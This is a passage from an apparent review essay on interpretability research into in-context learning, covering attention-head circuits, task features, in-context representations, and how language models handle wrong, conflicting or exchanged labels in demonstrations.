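The head now copies about seven times as much from each label, whether or not it matches, although nothing at the label tokens has changed. In this idealised case, the gate lets more label information through without making the head better at choosing between labels.

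The real heads came close to this. Adding g also widened the gap between matching and other labels, but only by 0.34 to 0.48 nats. When Gao and Gao patched in the whole repeated-label twin instead, the sink's score fell by a similar amount but the gap didn't widen. The slight widening may therefore come from steering rather than from the model's own gate.

When the gate is closed, the readers still copy whatever is at the first token. In Qwen, that token is the first word of the prompt because the model adds no start marker. On prompts without repeated labels, setting the token's value to zero in the reader layers lowered the margin by 0.33 nats, and replacing it with the value from another prompt lowered the margin by 1.50. When labels repeated, setting the value to zero had little effect.

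#### How much of the gate works through the readers

If the steps above are right, g should act through the readers' queries. To test this on prompts without repeats, Gao and Gao removed the duplicate-token heads and added g at the final arrow in layer 23. They then removed g from only the query inputs of twenty readers. One unit of g is the normal difference between the twins.

| Intervention | Change in margin, one unit | Change in margin, two units |
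|---|---|---|
| g added | +0.58 | +0.90 |
| g added, then removed from the readers' queries | +0.43 | +0.61 |
| g added, then a random direction removed from those queries | +0.58 | +0.92 |

Removing g from the queries cancels a quarter to a third of the increase. But 0.15 nats of that increase came from removing the duplicate-token heads, before any g was added. The readers account for 35 to 39 per cent of the increase that g itself produced. In another run, their share was about half.

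The route for the rest of the effect is unknown. Removing g from the queries of every head from layer 23 up cancelled no more of the effect than removing it from those of the twenty readers, and removing it from the inputs to the MLPs had no specific effect. Gao and Gao suggest that the readers' queries may carry more of the signal than subtracting one direction can remove, or that many other heads each read a little of it. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with the result for all heads' queries, unless those other heads read g in some other way.

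The gate also doesn't control all readers equally. Removing the duplicate-token heads on prompts with repeated labels raised one layer 29 reader's attention to the sink from 21 to 40 per cent, but the attention of two other strong readers didn't move back towards the sink.

Still, g affects the margin in both directions, as a gate should. With a newly fitted direction and no heads removed, subtracting one unit from repeated-label prompts lowered the margin by 0.72 nats, and subtracting two lowered it by 1.80. Adding two units to prompts without repeats raised the margin by 0.78 nats, but adding one raised it by only 0.25, with an interval that included zero. This is gradual gating, and most of it may not work the way Gao and Gao describe.

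### A three-stage circuit for repeating a word

The best evidence for strengthening comes from the task with random words, in which the third word of each demonstration repeats either the first or the second. In this prompt it repeats the first, so the answer is "tiger":

```
lamp^river^lamp
cloud^spoon^cloud
tiger^paper^
```

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang and colleagues proposed that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 solves this in three stages, with a different group of heads for each:

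1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, act at the third word. At the second "lamp", such a head attends to the first "lamp" and copies its place in the line instead of the word itself. The residual stream there now records, in effect, "same as the first word".
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third words of the demonstrations and write which role comes next, that of the first word or the second.
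3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, attend to the word in the query that has this role, "tiger", and copy it.

To find heads that carry the role, the researchers patched between lines such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". Both end in the same word, so a change in the answer must come from that word's role. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the rule and swapped the two query words. As expected, the effects appeared at the third words in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle and later layers.

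Ablating the top-scoring heads of any group quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero. Ablating low-scoring heads from the same layers did this only once almost every head in the model was ablated. Yang and colleagues conclude that the top-scoring heads are necessary and sufficient, but they use "sufficient" to mean only that changing the heads' outputs changes the answer as predicted. They didn't test whether these heads could do the task with the others disabled.

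The roles are also not completely abstract. The outputs of the first two groups depend mostly on the role but still carry some information about the particular word.

The symbolic induction heads are largely the same as the FV heads. A head's score for symbolic induction correlates at 0.82 with its function-vector score on this task, but at only 0.13 with its score for ordinary induction. This suggests that a function vector might here specify the role of the word that the retrieval heads should copy.

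### Growth from one demonstration to ten

The 70-billion-parameter model was already 95 per cent accurate with two demonstrations, so it shows the circuit only once it works well. Wessel studied smaller models that need more help. Gemma-2 2B gets 17 per cent right with one demonstration, 93 with four and 99 with ten. She scored heads in the same way, by how far patching one head between the two rules shifts the logits towards the other answer. These are the scores of some leading heads, averaged over both rules:

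| Model and head | 1 demonstration | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, symbolic induction (layer 14) | 1.40 | 2.73 | 5.78 | 9.02 |
| Gemma-2 2B, retrieval (layer 18) | 0.82 | 2.48 | 3.94 | 6.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, symbolic induction (layer 13) | 1.47 | 2.55 | 4.60 | 6.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, symbolic induction (layer 20) | 2.20 | 3.51 | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, retrieval (layer 24) | 1.19 | 2.18 | 3.26 | 3.69 |

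The score of the Gemma head in layer 14 increased the most, growing about eightfold on one of the rules between one and ten demonstrations. In Gemma and Llama, four of the top five symbolic induction heads stayed in the top five throughout. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.1 heads or less. The two top-scoring Gemma heads also scored highest on a different task involving letter patterns, such as turning "a b c" into "a b d", and their scores grew there too. Wessel concludes that demonstrations amplify a circuit that is already present.

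Qwen is harder to classify. Its leading symbolic induction head had a smaller effect with ten demonstrations than with one, and no other head stayed in the top five. The head that ranked second with ten demonstrations was outside the top five with one, so its effect then was at most 0.27. With ten, its effect was 1.09, at least four times as large. Wessel treats this as reranking among the leading heads, but it could equally be called recruitment.

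A head's score can also rise even if its own output doesn't grow, because the same change in that output will shift the logits further if later components respond to it more strongly. So the scores show that the pathway as a whole becomes more effective, but not which part of it changes.

### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al., 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to divide the process into finer parts than attention heads. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as the name of a country.

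They started from task vectors, which are close relatives of function vectors. Each was the average residual stream at the arrows of few-shot prompts, taken at layer 12 of the 18 in Gemma-1 2B. Passing a task vector through the autoencoder gave more than ten features, most of them irrelevant, and lost part of the vector's effect. So they adjusted the features' weights θ to minimise

loss on prompts without demonstrations + λ · (sum of the absolute values of θ).

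The first term keeps the vector effective and the second pushes unnecessary weights to zero. This removed about 70 per cent of the features with little loss of effect.

Many of the remaining features are called task-execution features. In few-shot prompts, about 90 per cent of their activation is on the arrows, just before an output. They are also active in ordinary text, as when an antonym feature activates on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the antonym. Training must therefore have produced them for general use, and the demonstrations only activate them.

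A separate search found task-detection features, and 97 per cent of their activation was on the outputs of demonstrations. In the list of capitals, a detection feature would be active at "Paris", which completes a country-capital pair, and an execution feature would be active at the tab where the model predicts the next capital.

To test the connection, Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the direction of each task's strongest detection feature and measured the activation of its strongest execution feature. The activation fell substantially on most tasks. The exceptions were naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form, where the link was unusually weak.

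They kept all attention weights fixed during this test, so a detection feature could affect the execution feature only by changing what heads copy and what MLPs compute. The test would not detect a gate that works by redirecting attention, as in Qwen. It also measures how active the execution feature is, not whether the model gives the right answer.

These pairs of features are only part of the mechanism. Circuits needed about 500 features, counted separately for each type of token, to reach an average faithfulness of 0.6, and disabling a task also required several hundred. The search left out the first ten layers. It adds to the results on heads by directly linking a signal at the demonstrations to a later one that triggers the task, in a form that also occurs outside few-shot prompts.

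### Labels that bring in more heads

The best case for recruitment involves a change in the labels, not in the number of demonstrations. Gao and Gao gave Qwen the same twelve sentences with invented labels, with meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food", and with the meaningful labels exchanged, so that sentences about animals were labelled "food". In the ordinary version the demonstrations and the words' meanings support the same answer, and in the exchanged version they oppose each other. Averaging the two margins cancels the meanings and leaves the part that follows the demonstrations:

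(5.40 + 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.87 nats.

They then kept only the heads they had identified with invented labels, as in the earlier circuit-only test. Those heads had kept at least half of the margin on invented labels, but with meaningful labels the margin fell by 2.16 nats, to a quarter of its original 2.87. The 73 extra heads mentioned earlier are in layers 16 to 27, and a second search found 37 more in layers 28 to 35. Gao and Gao had predicted at most ten in the later layers. With all 110 added, the circuit came within 0.16 nats of the intact model, a difference that could be due to chance. A random set of the same size kept none of the margin.

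Switching from symbols to meaningful labels changes which heads matter, as well as strengthening the overall effect. The whole margin is more than three times as large with meaningful labels, so some heads would cross a fixed threshold of 0.03 nats even if every head's effect grew by the same factor. But uniform growth can't explain why the original heads' share of the margin fell so far. With meaningful labels, the individual effects of the other heads also added up to about 10 nats, compared with 3 for the original ones, though these sums aren't the effects of removing each group together.

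The extra readers attend to the same labels either way, but their output has a different effect. Gao and Gao suggest that many weak heads can raise the logit of a familiar word like "animal", while only a few can do this for an arbitrary token. The demonstrations activate the extra readers by giving them labels they can copy effectively, rather than by changing where they attend.

However, only two of the later-layer heads among the 110 are readers, and the rest include heads that suppress a label. The other models needed fewer added heads, 52 in Llama and 15 in SmolLM3.

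### Does context build new representations?

The accounts so far are based on the assumption that demonstrations work through components already formed in training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, argue that context can also reorganise a model's representations around a structure that exists only in the prompt.

One experiment placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a four-by-four grid. Llama-3.1-8B received a long sequence of words produced by moving at random from one word to a neighbour, and had to continue with any neighbour of the last word. For each word, the residual stream was averaged over its recent occurrences. After enough context, a plot of these averages along the two directions in which they varied most looked like the grid.

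They measured the match with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = sum over all pairs of neighbours of (distance between their average vectors)².

The energy is low when neighbours on the grid have similar vectors. (It would also be zero if all words had the same vector, but the plots show that they don't.) The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, and Park and colleagues infer that the reorganisation allows the model to do the task.

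An induction circuit, which is a much simpler mechanism, would also work. It copies whatever word followed "apple" earlier in the sequence, and that word must be a neighbour of "apple", so the answer is always valid. The same circuit could also produce the grid as a by-product. At every word, its previous-token heads add information about the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Over many occurrences, the average vector for "apple" therefore comes to include some information about each of its neighbours.

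A small calculation shows how this can produce a grid without anything like a search for structure. Suppose the words start as perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each word has four neighbours. If we add to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors, two neighbouring words have a cosine similarity of 0.4 and two diagonal ones 0.1, while words more than two steps apart still have a similarity of 0.

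Ablations in the same model support this explanation. Setting the 32 strongest induction heads to zero greatly reduces accuracy but leaves the grid visible in the plot, so a model can have the grid and still do badly at the task. Setting the 32 strongest previous-token heads to zero disrupts the grid, and accuracy stops improving with more context. Setting random heads to zero makes little difference.

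Park and colleagues had considered recall from the prompt and rejected it. For a graph of n words, they calculated the chance that a given word has appeared after l steps as 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l. With 25 words, this chance reaches 98 per cent after 100 steps, but the model's accuracy rose along a different curve, with a slow phase and a fast one. They also tried a version in which the word must have appeared twice. But both baselines assume recall is perfect once the word has appeared often enough. Induction heads could improve gradually as pairs recur, so the mismatch doesn't rule them out.

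The simpler account is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the grid appears late when previous-token heads work from the start of the sequence. Park and colleagues found in a preliminary test that changing the words' positions along the plotted directions affected the predictions. When they used the days of the week in a new circular order, the new circle appeared alongside the normal one, in directions with less variation.

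*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduced the change in geometry but found that models have trouble using it. So context alters the representations, but an induction circuit built during training better explains the accuracy on this task.

### Was the circuit there, or did the patch supply the answer?

Demonstrations don't change the weights, so in one sense every circuit they activate was already there. Wessel makes the stronger claim that the later stages already work with few or no demonstrations and only lack a strong enough input. Her main evidence is the patching from ten demonstrations described earlier, which raised Gemma's accuracy with one demonstration from 17 to 88 per cent. With no demonstrations, a similar patch raised it from 1 to 56 per cent.

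The prompt with no demonstrations contains only "tiger^paper^". After patching, the model outputs "tiger" or "paper", depending on which rule the source prompt followed. But the source prompt ends with the same two words, so the model's retrieval heads may already have copied "tiger" while processing it. If so, the patch writes the answer directly into the residual stream, and the model does not have to compute it.

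Wessel ran several controls. The table gives percentage accuracy on the rule that repeats the first word. The abstraction heads act at the third word of a demonstration, and the symbolic induction and retrieval heads act at the end of the prompt.

| Heads patched | Gemma, none | Gemma, one | Llama, none | Llama, one | Qwen, none | Qwen, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1.0 | 16.5 | 2.5 | 59.5 | 0.0 | 27.0 |
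| Random | 0.5 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 66.5 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| Retrieval | 17.5 | 67.0 | 48.0 | 84.5 | 15.5 | 86.0 |
| Induction | 31.0 | 70.5 | 35.5 | 83.0 | 6.5 | 82.5 |
| Induction, source with other words | 23.0 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 1.0 | 56.0 |
| Abstraction | – | 19.5 | – | 82.0 | – | 57.0 |
| All groups | 56.0 | 87.5 | 72.0 | 94.5 | 44.0 | 95.5 |

("None" and "one" are the number of demonstrations in the patched prompt.)

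The results for random heads show that the effect is specific, but they don't rule out that the patch supplied the answer. Patching the retrieval heads alone has a large effect, especially in Llama. Wessel argues that if the patch merely injected the answer, accuracy would match the 99 per cent that Gemma reaches with ten demonstrations. On this argument, the lower accuracy implies that the model computes the rule. This doesn't follow, because patching a few heads might inject the answer only partially.

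Two other rows are much better evidence. When the source prompt contains entirely different words, the patch can't include the answer, only something like "repeat the first word", which the model must apply to its own query. Even with no demonstrations, the patch raises accuracy to 23 per cent in Gemma and 38.5 per cent in Llama, but only to 1 per cent in Qwen. On the other rule, Qwen's accuracy rises from 2.5 to 26.5 per cent. So the later heads can use a rule on its own, though much less reliably than the headline figures suggest.

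The abstraction heads provide an even cleaner test because they act before the query appears, so their outputs can't contain its answer. Patching them raises accuracy from 59.5 to 82 per cent in Llama and from 27 to 57 per cent in Qwen, well above the random controls, but by only three percentage points in Gemma. The demonstration's text is identical in both prompts, so the gain in Llama and Qwen must come from what the nine earlier demonstrations and the later position in the prompt add to its representation.

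Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, applied a similar test to small transformers they trained from scratch on this kind of task, with a single demonstration. They averaged the residual stream at the demonstration's third word separately for each rule. In a new prompt, they subtracted one average and added the other. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the standard model switched to the other rule's answer every time. An average over many prompts doesn't contain the new prompt's answer, so the swap can only have changed which query word the model selects.

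However, these models had abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, a rotation of the residual stream after the abstraction heads moved the right query word into the directions that determine the output. A change at the demonstration can therefore control the answer through quite different later mechanisms, and a successful swap doesn't show which one the model has.

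Wessel also tested the later stages in Gemma with a function vector, built by averaging head outputs over many ten-demonstration prompts. This vector can't contain the answer to a particular query either. Adding it at layer 12 to prompts without demonstrations raised accuracy from 1 to 86 per cent. Accuracy was still 65 per cent with the seven symbolic induction heads set to zero, but only 13 per cent with the nine retrieval heads set to zero. On the other rule, accuracy with the vector was 89 per cent. Removing the induction heads made no difference, while removing the retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 29 per cent. The vector can largely replace the induction heads, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to copy the right word.

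She had to multiply the vector by 25 to get this result. At its original size, the vector raised accuracy only to 2 per cent. Accuracy reached 22 per cent at five times that size and 55 per cent at ten times, but fell back to 22 per cent at a hundred times. The retrieval heads can therefore act on such a signal without demonstrations in the prompt. But real demonstrations reach 99 per cent accuracy with head outputs of ordinary size, so they must also supply something this vector lacks, or supply the signal in more than one place.

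## What happens when demonstrations conflict or mislead

A prompt can mislead a model in several ways, which don't all involve the same heads. In the foo/bar prompt, labeling a pleasant sentence "bar" is wrong only because other demonstrations use "bar" for complaints, since the word has no relevant meaning of its own. Labeling a pleasant sentence "negative" is wrong whatever the rest of the prompt contains. If a prompt labels every pleasant sentence "negative" and every complaint "positive", its demonstrations are consistent with one another but contradict the labels' normal meanings.

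| Labels in the prompt | Do the demonstrations agree with one another? | Do they agree with the words' meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| "foo" and "bar", one of them changed | No | No relevant meaning |
| "positive" and "negative", exchanged throughout | Yes | No |
| "positive" and "negative", at random | No | About half the time |

Studies of "wrong labels" have used all of these, which accounts for some of their apparent disagreements.

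### When random labels do little harm

The best-known early result is that wrong labels in the demonstrations barely reduce performance. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Replacing every label with one drawn at random from the possible labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

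Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the demonstrations' inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups Min and colleagues tried. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when they asked the model for the label directly. They concluded that demonstrations help mostly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels are possible and how the prompt is laid out, and that the pairing of inputs with labels matters little.

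That conclusion was too broad, even for the models of 2022. With two classes, about half of random labels are correct. Several of the models were also no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so bad labels could not lower their accuracy much. GPT-J, with six billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong.

The sports task of Bakalova and colleagues suggests why the harm varies between tasks. It was the only one of their five tasks on which the circuit still worked with wrongly paired inputs and outputs, keeping more than 90 per cent of the full model's accuracy. They infer that the model recognises this task from the kinds of word alone. Once the prompt has shown that people are paired with sports, the model can recall the query athlete's sport from training, even if the demonstrations pair athletes with the wrong sports.

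This can't be the full explanation, because a country and a capital also have one obvious relation, yet pairs such as France and London made the model fail, often by giving another output of the right kind. Bakalova and colleagues don't explain why the kinds of word are enough for athletes but not for countries. They also changed only the information that reached the final tab, so the links between demonstrations still carried information from correct pairs. A prompt that contained the wrong sports might do more harm.

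### Late heads that copy false labels

The harm from wrong labels becomes clear with more demonstrations. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave eleven models up to 40 demonstrations from 14 classification datasets. In their main test, every sentence of one class had the same wrong label. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J scored 28 points lower on these prompts than on prompts with correct labels. The drop was 15 points with random labels and 12 points when half the labels were correct.

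GPT-J's errors followed the wrong labels in the demonstrations rather than simply reflecting confusion. On datasets with more than two classes, where it could have made many kinds of errors, it increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the demonstrations gave to the query's class. After 40 demonstrations, it did so about twice as often as at the start.

To see where in the network this happens, Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream after an intermediate layer to get a provisional answer at each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was much the same with correct and incorrect demonstrations. In GPT-J, the two accuracies separated between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct labels and fell with incorrect ones. On all but one dataset, stopping GPT-J after layer 16 gave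 better answers on prompts with incorrect demonstrations than running the whole model, an effect they call overthinking.

They then zeroed either the attention heads or the MLPs in the late layers. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Wrong labels, intact | Wrong labels, late heads zeroed | Wrong labels, late MLPs zeroed | Correct labels, intact | Correct labels, late heads zeroed |
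|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.7 | 60.9 |

Zeroing the late heads in GPT-J gave the whole benefit of stopping early. It did not help in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, so the evidence that late heads cause the problem is much stronger for GPT-J than for the other models.

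Halawi and colleagues traced the effect to what they call false induction heads. These heads attend to the labels of earlier demonstrations, especially labels that follow inputs of the same class as the query, and make the model more likely to output those labels. When they removed five of these, about 1 per cent of the model's total, GPT-J's accuracy with wrong labels moved closer to its accuracy with correct ones. The difference shrank by 38.9 per cent on average, and accuracy with correct labels barely changed.

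This description also fits Gao and Gao's reader heads, apart from the word "false". A head that copies the labels of similar sentences will copy wrong labels if the prompt contains them. Halawi and colleagues suggest that the heads act late because only the later layers compute whether each demonstration is correct. But Gao and Gao's reader heads also act in the later layers, on invented labels that can't be true or false. The simpler explanation is that heads that look up labels by class can only act after earlier layers have computed the class.

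The same heads matter little when the labels are correct because the model can often answer from the meaning of a label such as "positive". The heads then only add support to an answer the model would have given anyway.

Off-by-one addition fits this pattern, since "1+1=3" is a false demonstration. Ye and colleagues point out that in both cases the model first arrives at the ordinary answer, and later heads change it to match the prompt. Disabling such heads to make a model more truthful is risky because, in off-by-one addition, the heads that produce the "false" answer are the ones that apply the user's rule.

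### One demonstration against the rest

In all these prompts the model could fall back on what it knew about sentiment or arithmetic. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, chose tasks that a model can't do without demonstrations, and then corrupted just one demonstration. In one task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication. A prompt might contain

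```
8 ? 6 = 14
3 ? 5 = 8
7 ? 2 = 5
9 ? 4 = 13
```

and then ask for 6 ? 3. Three demonstrations use addition and one uses subtraction, so the answer that follows the majority is 9. In the other task, made-up words stand for colours and objects, and one demonstration translates the colour word differently from the others.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion. Without demonstrations, the models solved 32 to 42 per cent of the sums and correctly translated 3 to 8 per cent of the colour words. Four correct demonstrations raised accuracy to between 82 and 99 per cent.

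One corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell with eight demonstrations, when the other seven agreed. The drop also depended on the corrupted demonstration's position in the list, although every demonstration was equally informative. When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the corrupted operator in 81 per cent of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. Choosing at random between the two wrong operators would have given about 50 per cent.

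A corrupted demonstration is worse than an ambiguous one like "put, put", because it fits only the wrong task.

#### Two kinds of head

Jiao and colleagues trained probes to detect whether the demonstrations used a particular operator. When three demonstrations used addition and one used subtraction, the probes detected both operators, most clearly from the early to the middle layers. Probes can't show whether the model uses this information. When the researchers applied the logit lens to prompts that asked for the operator's name, they found clear predictions only in the late layers. In the last layer they list, corrupting one demonstration lowered the right operator's probability from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised the wrong operator's from 0 to 0.22. The wrong operator therefore had more than half the right one's probability, with only a third as many demonstrations.

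They therefore propose that the model creates the conflict in its earlier layers and resolves it, sometimes badly, in the later ones. They look for separate heads responsible for each stage.

For the earlier stage they looked for "vulnerability heads", which attend to one demonstration a great deal and also change their output a great deal when that demonstration is corrupt. At the last position of the prompt, the score for a head and a demonstration is

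vulnerability = average attention per token × ‖corrupted output − clean output‖ / ‖clean output‖.

If a head gives each token of the third demonstration 4 per cent of its attention, and corrupting that demonstration changes the head's output by half its length, the score is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. Most of the high-scoring heads in Qwen3-4B were in the early and middle layers.

For the later stage, they looked for "susceptible heads". They scored each head by how much its direct contribution to the logit difference between the right and wrong operators dropped from the clean prompt to the corrupted one. A head that contributes +0.3 on the clean prompt and −0.1 on the corrupted one scores 0.4. Most of the susceptible heads were in the late layers, but the score is biased toward late heads because it counts only what a head writes directly to the output.

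Neither score shows that a head causes errors, so the researchers masked the top heads and measured accuracy on corrupted sums. The table shows the relative change in accuracy, in per cent, after masking 5, 8 and 10 heads.

| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.6 / 4.9 / 8.5 | 10.3 / 8.4 / 8.2 | −0.9 / −2.3 / −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9 / 0.9 / 1.6 | 1.6 / 1.9 / 1.9 | −0.4 / −2.1 / −4.2 |
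| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 / 11.1 / 8.2 | 0.9 / 4.3 / 1.3 | −0.7 / −2.2 / −4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 / 4.6 / 2.0 | 1.3 / 2.0 / 1.4 | −0.9 / −2.6 / −4.9 |

Jiao and colleagues summarise this as an improvement of over 10 per cent, but only the two best of 24 results were that large. The median is about 2 per cent. These are also relative changes, so an improvement of 11.1 per cent on an accuracy of 60 per cent would add less than 7 percentage points. No gain reached 2 per cent in Qwen3-4B, the model whose heads they describe in most detail. The comparison with random heads is more convincing, because masking random heads made every model worse, and masking more of them made the models worse still.

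Masking vulnerability heads also reduced the variation between positions by 12 to 23 per cent, which supports the idea that these heads help make some positions more harmful than others. It lowered the scores of the top susceptible heads more than masking random heads did, so the vulnerability heads and susceptible heads seem to be connected.

In Qwen3-4B, the sums and the made-up words shared ten of their top 20 susceptible heads and four of their top 20 vulnerability heads. Masking the ten susceptible heads found on the made-up words improved accuracy on the sums by an average of 3.8 per cent, while masking the ten found on the sums themselves improved it by 3.2 per cent. This transfer between tasks suggests that susceptible heads respond to conflict, or to minority evidence, in a fairly general way.

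The accuracy figures and the head scores, however, measure slightly different processes. Jiao and colleagues prompted the models to think step by step, and ran the Qwen models in extended thinking mode, with up to 2,048 tokens of output. But they chose the heads by what they do at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. That reasoning could correct for the odd demonstration or lead the model to the wrong operator, and masking a head might affect either. Scoring the first token of an immediate answer, with and without the heads masked, would avoid this problem.

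### Heads that write against the last label

The order of demonstrations matters even when every demonstration is correct. In Qwen3-4B, the readers score the last label 0.5 to 0.85 nats higher than the first, which gives it about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention if the labels are otherwise equal. If the query is a complaint and the last demonstration is a pleasant sentence labelled "foo", this bias favors the wrong answer.

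Gao and Gao found 24 heads, which they call brakes, in layers 22 to 34. These heads lower the logit of the most recent label in the prompt. Earlier studies found similar heads in GPT-2 small, called negative heads, which lower the logit of a name that other heads are copying.

Removing the 24 brake heads on fresh prompts raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.88, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. With no heads removed, the margin on prompts with twelve demonstrations is about 0.68 nats, so removing the brake heads roughly triples it. Without them, the model is also biased toward whichever label came last.

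These two effects need separate explanations. If the last label is right about half the time, a pure bias towards it would help on some prompts and hurt on others, so it would barely change the average margin. A gain of 1.39 nats must mean the brakes also suppress the correct label, whether or not it came last. Gao and Gao's description allows for this, since they say the brakes write against a label the model is copying, and the readers mostly copy the correct one. The brakes apparently make the model less dependent on order, but also much less confident in the right answer.

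That exchange works only on average. Reordering twelve demonstrations leaves the mean margin unchanged, but it moves the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts, even with the brakes in place. That is more than the average margin, so a different order could easily change the answer on many prompts.

Gao and Gao suggest that the brakes, the heads that suppress the latest label, also decide which of two recent labels wins when demonstrations conflict. This seems plausible, but their brake experiments used consistent prompts. Researchers could test the idea by removing the brakes when only the last demonstration has the wrong label. If Gao and Gao are right, that demonstration should then do much more harm.

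### Separating demonstrations from the meaning of words

The remaining conflict is between the demonstrations and the ordinary meanings of the labels, as when every sentence about animals has the label "food".

Averaging Gao and Gao's margins for natural and exchanged labels, as described earlier, leaves the part that follows the demonstrations, which is 2.87 nats in Qwen3-4B. The same two margins also give the strength of the other side. Both count in favour of the label that the demonstrations support, so if R is the part that follows the demonstrations and P the part that follows the words' meaning, then

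natural margin = R + P, exchanged margin = R − P.

Half the sum of the two margins is R, and half their difference is P. For Qwen3-4B,

P = (5.40 − 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.52.

Across Qwen, SmolLM3 and Llama, R was about 2.7 to 2.9 nats and P about 2.2 to 2.7. Because R and P are nearly equal in models of this size, swapping the labels leaves only a small margin.

Any two margins have a half-sum and a half-difference, so the arithmetic always works and doesn't show that the model adds two independent contributions. With invented labels, whose meaning contributes nothing, Qwen's margin on the same sentences is about 1.6 nats. If R measured the demonstrations alone, it would stay near 1.6 with meaningful labels, but it is 2.87. Part of the increase comes from extra heads that become involved when the labels are real words, so the demonstrations' contribution depends on which words the model has to output.

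Some evidence suggests that the two parts also differ inside the network. Removing the MLPs outside the late group that Gao and Gao included in their circuit caused a drop of 3.8 nats with natural labels but only 1.1 with symbols. Removing the late heads outside the circuit raised P by about 2 nats in all three models, so many of those heads reduce the influence of the words' meaning.

The split also suggests why random labels can do so little harm. If the labels are random, the demonstrations support each answer about equally, so R should shrink towards zero while P remains. Qwen's margin would fall from 5.4 nats to about 2.5, which still clearly favours the correct label. Accuracy depends only on which label is ahead, so it might barely change even though the margin halves. Nobody has measured this on Gao and Gao's prompts, but the split predicts that random pairing should ruin accuracy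 with "foo" and "bar", because those labels have no meaning the model can use instead.

#### Exchanged labels and model size

Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) had shown the same conflict in models' answers in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They swapped the labels in the demonstrations but scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would score 0 per cent. Large models scored below chance, which means that they followed the demonstrations against the words' meaning. Small models did this much less. The GPT-3 models fell to chance but not below it, even when every label was swapped. Small models also lost more accuracy than large ones when the labels were unrelated words, which also suggests that they depend more on meaning.

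Gao and Gao repeated the comparison within the Qwen3 family, using base models and measuring margins in nats:

| Parameters | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | R (demonstrations) | P (meaning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | +0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | +0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | +1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The influence of word meaning more than doubles between the smallest model and the largest, but the influence of the demonstrations grows faster, and the answer depends on the difference between them. An ability that seems to appear at a certain size can therefore come from two quantities that both grow smoothly, once one overtakes the other.

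Gao and Gao also connect this to the brakes. They summed the individual effects of all the heads whose removal raises P, and the total grew from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 2.1, 3.6 and 4.0 in the larger ones. They single out this total because it rises with the exchanged-label margin at every size. The combined effect of the readers does too, and with only four models, almost any quantity that grows with size will match. The brakes may well help larger models follow exchanged labels, but this comparison can't show how much they contribute.

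The model size at which demonstrations override what the model learned in training should also depend on the number of demonstrations. GPT-J chose the swapped label more often as Halawi and colleagues added demonstrations, so a model that chooses the swapped and original labels equally often after twelve demonstrations might favor the swapped one after forty.

A model whose predictions match the exchanged labels about half the time can easily be mistaken for one that can't learn them. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models' predictions on film reviews matched the exchanged labels 51.6 per cent of the time on one dataset and 52.6 per cent on another. The paper cites an override rate of exactly zero to support its conclusion that such models can't override the words' meaning. That rate would be zero for any model, because the paper counts an override only if the prediction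 matches both the true label and the exchanged one, and those two labels are always different.

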